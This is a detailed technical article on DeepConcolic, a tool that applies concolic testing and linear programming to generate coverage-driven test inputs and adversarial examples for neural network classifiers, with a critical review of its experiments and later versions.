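# DeepConcolic: Concolic Testing of Deep Neural Networks

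## Testing neural networks before DeepConcolic

DeepConcolic is a method and software tool for testing deep neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple computing units called neurons. The tool runs a network on known inputs, finds parts of the network that none of them exercise, and computes new inputs that do. Concolic testing is a technique for ordinary programs that combines concrete runs with symbolic analysis. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, presented DeepConcolic as the first use of this technique on neural networks. They published the paper at that year's Automated Software Engineering conference in Montpellier. Its authors were Youcheng Sun, Min Wu, Wenjie Ruan, Marta Kwiatkowska and Daniel Kroening of the University of Oxford, and Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool. The UK Ministry of Defence sponsored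 part of the research, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, supported Kwiatkowska and Ruan through a grant on mobile autonomy.

### Networks, activation patterns and adversarial examples

A network that classifies handwritten digits, for example, can take as input a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format used in the standard MNIST collection. The input is then 784 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. In a feedforward network, values travel in one direction, from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, which here has ten neurons, one per digit. Each hidden or output neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant. Hidden neurons then usually apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. The output neuron with the largest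 value determines the label. Testing does not change the weights set during training.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate activation patterns with a small network. An input's activation pattern is the full record of which hidden neurons are on and which are off for that input. The network has two inputs, a and b, and the three neurons in its first hidden layer compute 4a + b, −2b and b − a. For the input (0, 1), these values are 1, −2 and 1, so the first and third neurons are on and the second is off. For (0.1, 0), they are 0.4, 0 and −0.1. Zero counts as on, so only the third neuron is off.

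Activation patterns matter because a ReLU network is linear within each one. Once the pattern fixes which neurons pass their value on and which output zero, the network only adds values and multiplies them by constants. The pattern therefore plays roughly the role that an execution path plays in a program. A network with 100 hidden neurons has 2^100 conceivable patterns, more than 10^30, although there may be many that no input can produce.

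Most of the faults that testers look for are adversarial examples. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, define one as an input that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after a minor, perhaps imperceptible, change. In one of their cases, a leading object recogniser misclassified a photograph of a traffic light after a few pixels were changed.

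Two measures of a "minor" change recur in this literature. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single input value, while the L0 distance is the number of values that change. If all 784 pixels of the digit shift by one grey level out of 255, the L∞ distance is about 0.004 and the L0 distance is 784. If a single pixel flips from black to white, both distances are 1. Neither distance measures how noticeable a change is to a person, and Wicker and colleagues concede that an ideal distance would follow human perception.

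### From proof to testing

Four of DeepConcolic's authors had already worked on verification, the attempt to prove that a network has some property. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) considers a region around one image in which every point should receive the same label. It reduces the region to a finite set of points and searches them exhaustively, carrying the analysis through the network layer by layer. If the steps are fine enough that no change of label between neighbouring points can be missed, the search is certain to find any adversarial example that the permitted changes can produce. The difficulty is the number of points, since allowing just two values for each pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit gives 2^784 images to consider.

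Wicker and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a two-player game. A standard image-processing algorithm finds features of the image, such as dark or light patches, without any knowledge of the network. One player picks a feature, and the other picks pixels in it and changes them. Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. With a minute per image, the method was competitive with existing attacks, but it is guaranteed to find the smallest change only as the search grows without limit.

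A third approach uses a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose the correct digit's score is 0.6 above the next highest, and this gap can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance from the original image. Then every image closer than 0.3 keeps its label. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, evaluate the network at a growing set of points, derive a bound of this kind around each, and stop when the upper and lower bounds on the output are within a chosen tolerance. The method can handle large networks, but the computation it needs grows with the number of pixels that may vary. It can show that there are no adversarial examples among the inputs it analyses, whereas Ruan and colleagues point out that a gradient-based attack that fails to find one has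 not shown that there is none.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), which shares five of DeepConcolic's six authors, distinguishes verification from testing by whether the method must provide provable guarantees. Verification must, while testing runs the network on many cases to find bugs or to build up evidence for a safety argument. Testing needs less computation, so it can handle larger networks. One adversarial example proves that the network is not robust at that image, but a thousand passed tests do not prove that it is robust. Testers therefore need some other way to judge whether a thousand tests are enough.

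### Coverage and concolic testing in ordinary software

Software engineers answer that question with coverage. A coverage criterion lists things that a set of tests, the test suite, should exercise, and the coverage score is the share that it does exercise. The simplest is statement coverage, which requires some test to execute each statement of the program. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed, is much stricter, and avionics guidance calls for it in the most critical software. It requires tests that show each condition in a decision affecting the outcome on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4":

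| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, and the decision flips. Tests 3 and 4 isolate the second condition in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate the third. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough here.

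Somebody still has to find inputs that reach the uncovered parts. In 2005 two tools automated this for C programs by combining concrete and symbolic execution. One was CUTE, by Koushik Sen, Darko Marinov and Gul Agha. The other was DART, in which Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen (2005), in *DART*, started from random testing and added an analysis of each run that steers the next one down a different path. Consider a program with two branches, one inside the other:

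```
read x, y
if y == 2*x + 10:
    if x > 1000:
        crash
```

The tool starts with x = 3 and y = 7. The first condition is false, so the program ends, and the tool records the path symbolically as "y ≠ 2x + 10". It then negates this record and gives "y = 2x + 10" to a constraint solver, which can keep x = 3 and return y = 16. The second run enters the outer branch but not the inner one, so its record is "y = 2x + 10 and x ≤ 1000". Negating the last part gives a third input, such as x = 1001 and y = 2012, which crashes the program. Random 32-bit integers would satisfy the first condition about once in four billion tries.

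The concrete runs take little compute and the solver works on one path at a time, but the number of paths grows combinatorially. In a later talk, also titled *DART*, Sen (2011) called this growth a primary challenge in scaling the technique to larger programs and suggested that better rules for choosing the next path could help.

### Network testing by spring 2018

None of these criteria carries over directly to a neural network, because the program that runs one executes much the same instructions for every input, and what the network has learned is stored in its weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the systems they tried, a single random input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. They argued that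 ordinary tests can miss errors triggered by rare combinations of neurons. For example, if a network mistakes a face for a car whenever a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron both respond strongly, ordinary test photographs will rarely reveal the error, because few of them show a red nose.

DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task and unlabelled seed inputs from which to start the search. It takes a seed that all the networks label alike and picks one network at random. It then repeatedly changes the input to lower that network's confidence in the shared label, keep the others' confidence high, and raise the output of some neuron that no test has yet activated. These quantities are differentiable, so their gradient gives the direction of each change. The search succeeds when the networks disagree on the label. Across 15 networks for tasks from digit recognition to malware detection,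 Pei and colleagues produced about one such input per second on a laptop. Using disagreement as the oracle, the rule that decides whether an answer is wrong, avoids the work of labelling but misses mistakes that every network shares.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tests steering networks from a self-driving competition one at a time, without the extra networks. It starts from seed photographs of the road and applies realistic changes such as rotation, blur, fog and rain. Its greedy search applies two transformations with random settings, keeps the new image if neuron coverage rises, and favours the transformations that worked. The oracle relies on the fact that a little fog should not change the steering angle much, and flags images on which the error is well above the network's usual error. Guidance clearly helped on one network, where 100 seed images activated 46% of the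 neurons, 7,000 unguided variants raised this to 75%, and 254 guided ones reached 88%. On another network, the 100 seeds alone activated 97%, so there was little coverage left to gain.

In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed a set of finer criteria. They ran the whole training set through a network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output. One criterion, neuron boundary coverage, measures the share of these limits that the tests go beyond, on the theory that defects may lie outside the range seen in training. They made their tests with four published adversarial attacks rather than a search of their own. On a small digit network with 148 neurons, the standard 10,000 test images scored 9.1% on boundary coverage. Adding 10,000 adversarial images from the most effective attack raised this to 16.2%, while adding the same number from another attack raised it to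 only 10.5%, so the kind of image evidently mattered.

The fourth proposal came from members of the DeepConcolic team. In March 2018, Sun, Huang and Kroening adapted MC/DC by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Sign-sign coverage, the closest of their four criteria to the original, requires pairs of inputs between which one neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer does, and a neuron in the next layer also switches. They wanted criteria stronger than neuron coverage, which a handful of training images can fully achieve, but weaker than one that covers safety directly, which is computationally intractable. Their method needed a single network and a set of images. It searched for inputs using linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints and can be used here because ReLU networks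 are piecewise linear.

### The case for a concolic method

Sun, Wu and colleagues hypothesised that concolic testing would suit neural networks better than random testing or symbolic execution alone. An image classifier may take tens of thousands of pixels as input, so random tests will rarely find unusual behaviour. A ReLU network also has far too many activation patterns to execute every path symbolically. A concolic tool could use concrete runs, which take little compute, to pick out a promising pattern and then analyse that pattern symbolically.

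This is a persuasive argument against random testing, but the tools of 2017 and 2018 did not sample at random either. The paper's complaints about those tools are more practical. Each was tied to particular criteria, whereas DeepConcolic would accept the criterion as an input. DeepXplore required several networks, and all of the others required a non-trivial set of starting images, whereas DeepConcolic could start with one network and one image. The paper also objects that the other methods mixed the oracle into the search for tests. That is true of DeepXplore, which searches for inputs on which its networks disagree, but hardly of DeepTest, which uses only coverage to guide its search and checks the steering angles afterwards.

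Linear programming, which Sun, Huang and Kroening had already used, made the idea workable. The conditions along a path through a program can be arbitrarily complicated, but the conditions for any one activation pattern in a ReLU network are all linear, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

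## How DeepConcolic generates tests

DeepConcolic takes the coverage criterion as an input, so it needs a common notation for criteria. Sun, Wu and colleagues use a fragment of quantified linear arithmetic over rationals. A statement in this logic begins with "there is an input such that" or "for all inputs", or the equivalent for a pair of inputs. The rest adds and subtracts neuron values, multiplies them by constants and compares the result with zero. It can join such comparisons with "and" and "not", or count how many in a list are true. It cannot multiply two neuron values together, because the result would not be linear.

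### Requirements and coverage

Each statement is one coverage requirement, and a criterion is a set of requirements. In the formulas below, u(n, x) is the value of neuron n before ReLU for input x, and on(n, x) means that n is on. The language can express "on" because ReLU leaves a value unchanged exactly when the neuron is on. The symbol ∃ means "there is", f(x) is the network's output, and double bars denote distance.

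```
Neuron coverage (NC), for each hidden neuron n:
    ∃x.  on(n, x)

Sign-sign coverage (SSC), for each hidden neuron m
and each neuron n in the next hidden layer:
    ∃x1, x2.  on(m, x1) ≠ on(m, x2)
         and  on(n, x1) ≠ on(n, x2)
         and  on(p, x1) = on(p, x2) for every other p in m's layer

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC), for each hidden neuron n:
    ∃x.  u(n, x) > high(n)
    ∃x.  u(n, x) < low(n)

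Lipschitz coverage with constant c, for each input region X:
    ∃x1, x2 in X.  ‖f(x1) − f(x2)‖ > c · ‖x1 − x2‖
```

DeepConcolic measures coverage as the fraction of requirements that the tests in the suite satisfy.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* gives an example of tests that meet every NC requirement but no SSC requirement. Its small network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which gives six NC requirements and nine SSC requirements, one for each pair of neurons in adjacent layers. The tests (0, 1) and (0.1, 0) together turn on all six neurons, so NC is 100%. SSC is zero because two neurons in the first hidden layer switch on or off between the tests, and SSC allows only one to switch. Adding the test (0, −1) raises SSC to two out of nine, because between (0.1, 0) and this test only the first neuron in the first hidden layer switches, and two neurons in the next layer switch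 as well.

SSC does not isolate a cause as strictly as MC/DC does with true-or-false conditions, because it holds the other neurons' on/off states fixed but not their values. Sun, Huang and colleagues say that a pair of tests like the one in this example shows one neuron independently affecting another. But one of the second-layer neurons that switch falls from 0.8 to −14 between the two tests, and almost all of that fall comes from a first-layer neuron that stays on. That neuron rises from 0 to 2 and has a weight of −7. Had it stayed at 0, switching off the other first-layer neuron would have lowered the second-layer neuron's value only to 0, which still counts as on.

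NBC has two requirements per neuron, one for each bound. Ma and colleagues originally applied the bounds to a neuron's output after its activation function, but DeepConcolic applies them to the value before ReLU. If a ReLU neuron was off for at least one training image, its lowest training output is zero, and no test can produce a lower output. The value before ReLU can be negative, so a test may still bring it below the lower bound.

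Unlike the other requirements, the Lipschitz requirement counts against the network when it is satisfied, because two inputs that satisfy it show that c is not a valid Lipschitz constant in that region. If c is valid there, no such pair exists and full coverage is impossible. The regions are overlapping boxes, chosen so that any two inputs within a set distance of each other share at least one box.

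The formula above corrects what seems to be a mistake in both the published paper and the preprint. Sun, Wu and colleagues write the left-hand side with the index of layer 1 and describe it as the vector of values in the input layer. Read that way, the formula would compare the distance between two inputs with c times the same distance, so it would hold for any network whenever c is at least 1. But they report ratios well above 1 and link large ones to vulnerability to adversarial changes, so the left-hand side must be the change in the network's output.

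Checking whether a given suite satisfies a requirement takes time polynomial in the size of the suite, because at worst the tool tries every pair of tests (499,500 pairs for a suite of 1,000). Deciding whether any suite could satisfy the requirement is NP-complete. A proposed test is easy to check, but no known method finds one or rules one out quickly in every case. DeepConcolic therefore searches for a test and gives up on a requirement when the search takes too much computation, even though a suitable test might exist.

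### The main loop

The published algorithm takes a network, a set of requirements, a ranking rule and a seed input. It runs as follows:

1. Put the seed in the test suite.
2. Remove every requirement that the suite already satisfies.
3. Run the network on the tests in the suite, and pick the test and the remaining requirement that look closest to each other.
4. Starting from that test, solve for a new input that satisfies the requirement.
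5. If the new input is valid, add it to the suite and return to step 2.
6. If it is not, return to step 3. Once a set cost limit is exceeded, record the requirement as failed and move on.
7. Stop when every requirement has been either satisfied or recorded as failed.

Step 2 saves much work because an input computed for one neuron often activates others too. Steps 3 and 4 are the concrete and symbolic halves of the method.

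The pseudocode's stopping condition refers to a set S that it never defines, while the text uses a set F of failed requirements. In the preprint, S holds the pairs of test and requirement for which the solver found no valid input. An implementation needs a record like this because the ranking depends only on the test suite and the remaining requirements, so it would otherwise return the same pair again after a failure.

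According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), users supply a dataset, a trained network and an output folder, and name a criterion and a distance measure. DeepConcolic chooses the search method based on the criterion and distance measure. It starts from one seed by default, but a setting allows more.

### Ranking tests and requirements

For neuron coverage, the tool looks for the inactive neuron that comes closest to switching on in any existing test. It multiplies each neuron's value before ReLU by a factor for its layer, then picks the test and neuron with the largest result. The factor adjusts for differences in the size of values between layers, which can be large. Sun, Wu and colleagues give the example of one layer whose lowest value is −10 and a next layer whose lowest is −100. A neuron at −2 in the second layer is arguably closer to switching on than a neuron at −1 in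 the first, and dividing by 100 and 10 ranks them that way, at −0.02 and −0.1. The tool estimates each factor by running the network on a large sample of inputs.

For SSC, the tool takes a neuron in the later layer and picks the neuron in the previous layer whose value is nearest zero, since that one should be the easiest to switch. This rule does not measure how close the later neuron is to switching, although the requirement needs both to switch. For NBC, the tool picks the neuron closest to one of its bounds. For Lipschitz coverage, it picks the pair of tests with the largest value of the change in output minus c times the change in input.

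These rules take little computation because they use values the network has already produced. They are also rough, since a neuron can be close to zero yet hard to move, for example because its incoming weights are small. Sun, Wu and colleagues describe the rules as heuristics that worked well in their experiments and say that alternatives exist. Someone who adds a new criterion also has to supply a ranking rule, so the tool is not fully automatic for every criterion a user can write in the common notation.

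### Linear programming

The tool now has a starting test and a neuron to switch on. It treats the new input's pixels and each neuron's values before and after ReLU as unknowns. One set of constraints sets each value before ReLU equal to the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. A second set fixes which neurons are on or off. A neuron that is on must have a value of at least zero before ReLU and output that same value, while a neuron that is off must have a negative value before ReLU and output zero. Fixing these states makes every constraint linear.

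For neuron coverage, the tool keeps every neuron in the earlier layers in the state it had on the starting test and reverses the state of the target. The other neurons in the target's layer and all neurons in later layers are left unconstrained, because they do not affect the target. To minimise the L∞ distance from the starting test, the tool adds one unknown, d, requires that no pixel change by more than d, and has the solver make d as small as possible. Euclidean distance would not work because it involves squares.

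Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, one neuron h = ReLU(x1 − x2), and a neuron in the next layer whose value before ReLU is u = h − 0.3. The suite contains two tests, and neither turns on the second neuron:

| Test | x1 − x2 | h | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The ranking rule chooses the second test, because −0.1 is closer to zero. On that test h is on, so the linear program is:

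```
minimise d
subject to   h = x1 − x2,   h ≥ 0
             h − 0.3 ≥ 0
             −d ≤ x1 − 0.6 ≤ d
             −d ≤ x2 − 0.4 ≤ d
             0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,   0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
```

The difference x1 − x2 has to grow from 0.2 to 0.3. Raising x1 and lowering x2 by 0.05 each achieves this with the smallest possible L∞ distance, 0.05, and gives the solution (0.65, 0.35).

The linear program has no solution when the starting test is (0.4, 0.6). Neuron h is off on that test, so the constraints hold its output at zero, and u stays at −0.3 for every choice of x1 and x2 and cannot reach zero. Yet the input (0.65, 0.35), only 0.25 away, turns the neuron on. When the program has no solution, no input with the chosen on/off pattern meets the requirement, but an input with another pattern may. Sun, Huang and colleagues write that linear programming returns an input pair "as long as one exists", which is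 true only within the pattern that the program encodes.

The choice of starting test can therefore determine whether the program has a solution, but the ranking rule does not check this. If the second test had been (0.5, 0.5), u would have been −0.3 on both tests and the rule would have ranked them equally. But of the two, only (0.5, 0.5) gives the program a solution, because h is exactly zero there and so counts as on.

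For SSC, the program reverses the activations of both neurons in the pair and preserves those of the other neurons in the earlier neuron's layer and of all neurons in the layers before it. (The paper's formula fixes only the layers before it, but the text and the definition of SSC require the rest of that layer to stay fixed too.) For NBC, the program keeps the whole activation pattern and requires the target neuron's value to pass whichever bound is nearer.

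Each program contains the neurons of every layer up to the target, so it grows with the network. Sun, Huang and colleagues consider the method suitable for small to medium-sized networks. They wrote a gradient-based search for networks with millions of neurons, which scales better but may fail to find a pair of inputs even when one exists.

### Search by running the network

Linear programming does not suit the L0 distance, because the number of changed pixels is not a linear function of the pixel values. For this distance, DeepConcolic uses a method that Ruan, Wu and colleagues designed to find the fewest pixels that must change to alter a network's label (*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, 2018).

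The method first tries a grid of values for each pixel, runs the network on the resulting images, and records which value lowers the network's confidence in the original label the most. It then applies these changes together, starting with those that lower confidence the most, until the label flips, and undoes any that weren't needed. To get closer to the true minimum number of changed pixels, it repeats the process with pairs of pixels, then triples and larger groups. Ruan, Wu and colleagues adapt the method to neuron coverage by changing pixels until a chosen neuron activates instead of until the label flips.

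The method does not fix an activation pattern, so it can succeed where the linear program fails. In the example above, it could start from (0.4, 0.6) and turn on the second neuron by raising x1 to 0.9. This changes one value, but by a large amount (0.5).

The drawback is that the number of images grows quickly as more pixels are changed. With ten grid values per pixel, a 784-pixel digit has 7,840 single-pixel variants but about 31 million two-pixel variants and 80 billion three-pixel variants. Ruan, Wu and colleagues reduce the running time by packing many images into one array that a graphics processor evaluates in parallel. If the network has a known Lipschitz constant, they can also bound how far the best grid point is from the true optimum, because every possible value lies close to some grid value.

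Lipschitz tests use a third method, called compass search. From a starting point, it tries a step in each direction, moves if the result improves, and shortens the step if no direction helps. It needs no gradients. DeepConcolic applies it in stages within a small region around a given image:

1. Keep the image fixed and search for a second input whose output is as far as possible from the image's output. Stop if the ratio of output change to input change exceeds c.
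2. If it never does, keep the input just found and search for another whose output is as far as possible from that one's. Repeat from each new input.
3. When the ratio stops improving, give up on this value of c and return the best pair found.

The search maximises only the output change, which is simpler than maximising the ratio. This is reasonable in the first stage because the second input is at most a distance Δ from the image, so the ratio is at least the output change divided by Δ. In the second stage, the two inputs may lie on opposite sides of the image, up to 2Δ apart, so the guaranteed ratio is half as large for the same output change. In the preprint's experiments, Δ was 0.1 and each compass search could take at most 150 iterations.

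The repeated search visits a finite number of points and can settle at one where no small step increases the ratio, even though a larger ratio exists elsewhere. Sun, Wu and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe it as gradually covering the entire region.

Whether these last two methods are symbolic is also debatable. Sun, Wu and colleagues count them as symbolic analysis because, like constraint solvers, they "work with a set of test cases in a single run". But a linear program covers every input with a given activation pattern at once, without running the network on any of them. Compass search and the grid search evaluate the network at individual points, and neither has an equivalent of the path constraint that a concolic tool for ordinary programs would solve. DeepConcolic is concolic in the usual sense when it uses linear programming, but is closer to a coverage-guided search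 when it uses the other two methods.

### Validity and the oracle

Minimising the distance from the starting test does not guarantee a sensible image, because the tool may have generated the starting test too. Five steps of 0.1 could lead to an input 0.5 away from the original seed. The tool therefore compares each new input with a set of labelled inputs, such as the training data, and treats it as valid if it lies within a fixed distance of at least one of them.

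After test generation ends, the oracle finds the labelled input nearest to each test and compares the network's labels for the two. If the labels differ, the test fails and the tool reports an adversarial example. Sun, Wu and colleagues allowed an L∞ distance of up to 0.3, or an L0 distance of up to 100 pixels, between the two inputs. Both limits are generous for a small image, since the L0 limit would allow more than an eighth of the pixels in a handwritten digit to change completely.

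DeepConcolic uses distance as a substitute for human judgement. Sun, Huang and colleagues say that a network should ideally agree with human perception on every input, but that asking people to label so many images would cost too much. Their oracle is slightly more lenient than DeepConcolic's because it passes a test if any labelled input within the distance limit gets the same label as the test, whereas DeepConcolic considers only the nearest labelled input. The two oracles can give different results near the boundary between two classes, where a test may have correctly labelled neighbours from both classes.

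DeepConcolic's rule can go wrong in two ways. If the nearest labelled image shows a 4 but people would read the altered image as a 9, a network that correctly answers "9" fails the test. And because the formula compares two of the network's answers with each other, not with the true label, a network that misreads the original and altered images in the same way passes. The preprint avoids the second problem by assuming that the network classifies all the reference inputs correctly, which a tester can ensure by first removing the ones it gets wrong.

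## The 2018 results and later versions of the tool

Sun, Wu and colleagues tried DeepConcolic on two image classifiers they had trained themselves. One recognises MNIST digits, and the other sorts small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats and ships. Both networks have four convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. These are followed by two layers of 200 neurons in the MNIST network and one layer of 512 in the CIFAR-10 network. The experiments ran on a 24-core machine with a 12-hour limit, and the coverage figures are averages over at least ten runs.

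The neuron coverage runs started from one image, but for SSC and NBC the team started from 1,000 and tested only a subset of the neurons. Their claim that DeepConcolic can start from a single image is therefore based on neuron coverage, the least demanding of the three criteria.

### Comparison with DeepXplore

For the comparison, each tool started from one randomly chosen image. The team gave DeepXplore the network under test and two of its default networks. They ran DeepXplore in three modes, which change the lighting, cover part of the image with a rectangle, or black out small spots.

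| Network | DeepConcolic, L∞ | DeepConcolic, L0 | DeepXplore, range over three modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.60% | 95.91% | 80.77–82.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.98% | 98.63% | 77.56–83.25% |

DeepConcolic outperformed DeepXplore in every comparison, but its lead over DeepXplore's best mode ranged from 15.4 percentage points (CIFAR-10, L0) to 1.7 (CIFAR-10, L∞). Another version of the preprint has different figures, including a near tie for L∞ on CIFAR-10 (89.59% against 89.5%). The text of that version reports a 10-point lead for DeepConcolic on CIFAR-10, but this is true only of the L0 result.

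DeepXplore finished in seconds because the team gave it one seed and at most 1,000 gradient steps, and weighted disagreement between the networks ten times as heavily as activating new neurons. Its search from a seed succeeds as soon as the networks disagree, so its coverage figures probably describe one or two images. DeepConcolic kept adding tests until it found no more neurons to activate or ran out of time. Each tool also calculated its own coverage percentage, so the percentages are comparable only if both tools count neurons in the same way.

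The experiment shows that DeepConcolic can reach high neuron coverage starting from one image. It does not establish which tool would do better with equal time, an equal number of tests, or the large set of seeds that DeepXplore was designed for. It also omitted the simplest alternative, running more ordinary images, although a handful of them can be enough for full neuron coverage.

### Adversarial examples

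The team also reported how many adversarial examples the tests contained. For neuron coverage, the percentages were:

| Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 13.93% | 0.79% |
| L0 | 0.53% | 5.59% |

The "adversary %" column appears to be the share of generated tests that the oracle marked as failures, but the heading does not give the base, and the number of adversarial examples cannot be worked out from the percentages alone. The table also has no baseline, such as random changes of the same size, so it cannot show whether pursuing coverage made adversarial examples more common.

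The ranking of the two networks reverses when the distance measure changes. Sun, Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine coverage criteria under several distances. This is sensible, but the search method changed too. DeepConcolic uses linear programming for L∞ and a pixel-by-pixel search for L0, so the reversal could come from the search method as much as from the distance.

The closest adversarial examples differed from the original image by the smallest possible amount, an L∞ distance of 1/255 or an L0 distance of one pixel. But the count of adversarial examples includes all those within the oracle's generous cut-offs, so it mixes imperceptible changes with obvious ones. The L∞ cut-off of 0.3 allows every pixel to shift by up to 76 grey levels, which a person would easily see.

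The team left out SSC under the L0 distance because the pixel search took too much computation. They also acknowledge that NBC coverage was limited. One likely reason, at least under L∞, is that the linear program for NBC is restricted to inputs with the same activation pattern as the starting test.

### The Lipschitz test

For Lipschitz coverage, the team trained two more networks and took 50 test images from each collection. They considered every input within an L∞ distance of 0.1 of each image, and tried to refute values of the constant c from 0.01 to 20 in steps of 0.01. As a baseline, they sampled up to a million random pairs from the same region.

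On the first MNIST image, the largest ratio of output change to input change among the million random pairs was 3.23, and most were below 2. DeepConcolic's compass search found a ratio of 10.38, so any valid Lipschitz constant for that region must be at least that large. The search also found larger ratios than the random pairs did across the 50 images on both networks.

This is the only experiment in the paper with a random baseline. The difference is large, but the baseline is weak because random pairs change hundreds of pixels in unrelated directions, so their effects on the output tend to cancel out. A gradient-based search for large ratios would have been a harder test. The result is also a lower bound, so it can show that a region is sensitive but not that it is safe.

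### From research code to a demonstration

An early public copy of the repository, *DeepConcolic (Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks)* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018), has five commits and two example commands. Both commands run neuron coverage, one on MNIST with the L∞ distance and the other on CIFAR-10 with the L0 distance.

Sun, Huang and colleagues described the tool in its own paper, *DeepConcolic* (2019), and demonstrated it on 31 May at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Montreal. Kroening was again a co-author, and the other three, James Sharp, Matthew Hill and Rob Ashmore, worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK Ministry of Defence. The paper describes DeepConcolic as the first testing tool that lets users investigate particular parts of a network. In later versions, for example, a user can name the layers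 to test or select a single feature map, the set of neurons that apply the same filter across an image. The paper also states that the tool finds errors with enough rigour for safety-related applications, but the 2018 experiments on two small image classifiers are weak support for that.

### Testing a vehicle tracker

*Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes the first application of DeepConcolic to a larger system, software that tracks vehicles in aerial video. The footage covers about 35 square kilometres at 1.25 frames per second, and each vehicle is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels.

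The software compares each frame with a background image to find things that may have moved. One neural network then decides whether a small window contains a moving vehicle, and a second locates individual vehicles where several may be close together. A Kalman filter tracks a vehicle by predicting its next position from its estimated speed and direction, looking for a detection near that position, and correcting the estimate. The question was whether errors in the networks would cause errors in the track.

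DeepConcolic altered one to four consecutive frames so that the networks failed to detect the vehicle. Some of the tracks strayed from the original. In one example, altering frames 5 and 6 moved the track further from the original than altering frames 11 and 12, and the tracker eventually returned to the original path. In another, altering frames 9 and 10 disrupted the tracking more than altering frames 9, 10 and 11.

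Sun, Zhou and colleagues attribute this last result to uncertainty in the other components. The tracker's design may explain it. When the filter finds no detection nearby, it skips the correction and its search area grows. What it picks up next depends on which vehicles are in that area when detection resumes, so one more missed frame can improve or worsen the tracking.

These examples support the paper's main conclusion that testing the networks alone is not enough to judge the whole system. But they are individual tracks, and the paper gives no failure rate. It also does not compare DeepConcolic with an ordinary adversarial attack, which might have hidden the vehicles just as well.

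### The 2021 toolkit

By March 2021 DeepConcolic was one of four tools in a shared repository. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, a guide from a Liverpool-led team that Dstl funded, explains how to run them. DeepConcolic still handled only feedforward classifiers, but it had new search methods, new criteria and a new filter for implausible inputs.

One new search method uses gradients, an approach Sun, Huang and colleagues had already proposed for large networks. For SSC, users can also relax the criterion by letting a set share of the earlier layer's neurons switch at once, instead of just one. The other new method is fuzzing, which randomly changes existing inputs without aiming at any coverage requirement. The developers meant to alternate it with the symbolic search but had not yet done so.

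The 2021 version also changed the linear programs. In 2018 the solver looked for the nearest suitable input, but the 2021 version sets a minimum L∞ distance so that the tool explores further from its starting test. By default, it draws this minimum at random between 1/255 and about 0.104.

The tutorial's first example uses a network with 26,916 ReLU neurons and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. Starting from one image, the tool ran for 100 iterations to increase neuron coverage, using the L0 distance. This took less than a minute on a desktop processor and raised coverage from 36.49% to 56.94%. The tool generated 92 tests, four of which were adversarial, including one that differed from its starting image by a single pixel.

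The percentages correspond to 5,504 newly activated neurons, or about 60 per test. The first test changed one pixel and activated 126 neurons, although the tool targeted only one of them. This is possible because each pixel feeds many neurons in the first layer, and those neurons feed others.

Linear programming was much slower. The tutorial limits the corresponding L∞ example to the first layer and ten iterations, which take up to 15 minutes with the free solver. The ten tests together activated 75 new neurons, and none was adversarial. For SSC, the linear programs had more than 100,000 constraints, and finishing ten iterations in the same time required a commercial solver. Those iterations produced three tests and raised coverage from zero to 0.003%. At that rate, one percentage point would take about three days, which helps explain why the 2018 experiments covered only a subset of neurons.

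### Coverage of learned features

The largest addition replaces neurons with features. Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, argue that individual neurons have no clear meaning, and that tests should exercise the features a network has learned. Their method works in four steps:

1. Run a set of training images through the network and record the values in each chosen layer.
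2. Find a few directions along which these values vary, using a standard statistical technique such as principal component analysis. Treat each direction as a feature.
3. Divide the range of each feature into intervals.
4. Build a Bayesian network, a graph with probability tables, that records how likely each interval is given the intervals in the previous layer.

The basic criterion requires tests that reach every interval. A stricter one, modelled on MC/DC, requires combinations of intervals in successive layers. Berthier and colleagues use only features that are weighted sums of neuron values, so that linear programming still works. They also propose using the Bayesian network during operation to flag inputs unlike the training data.

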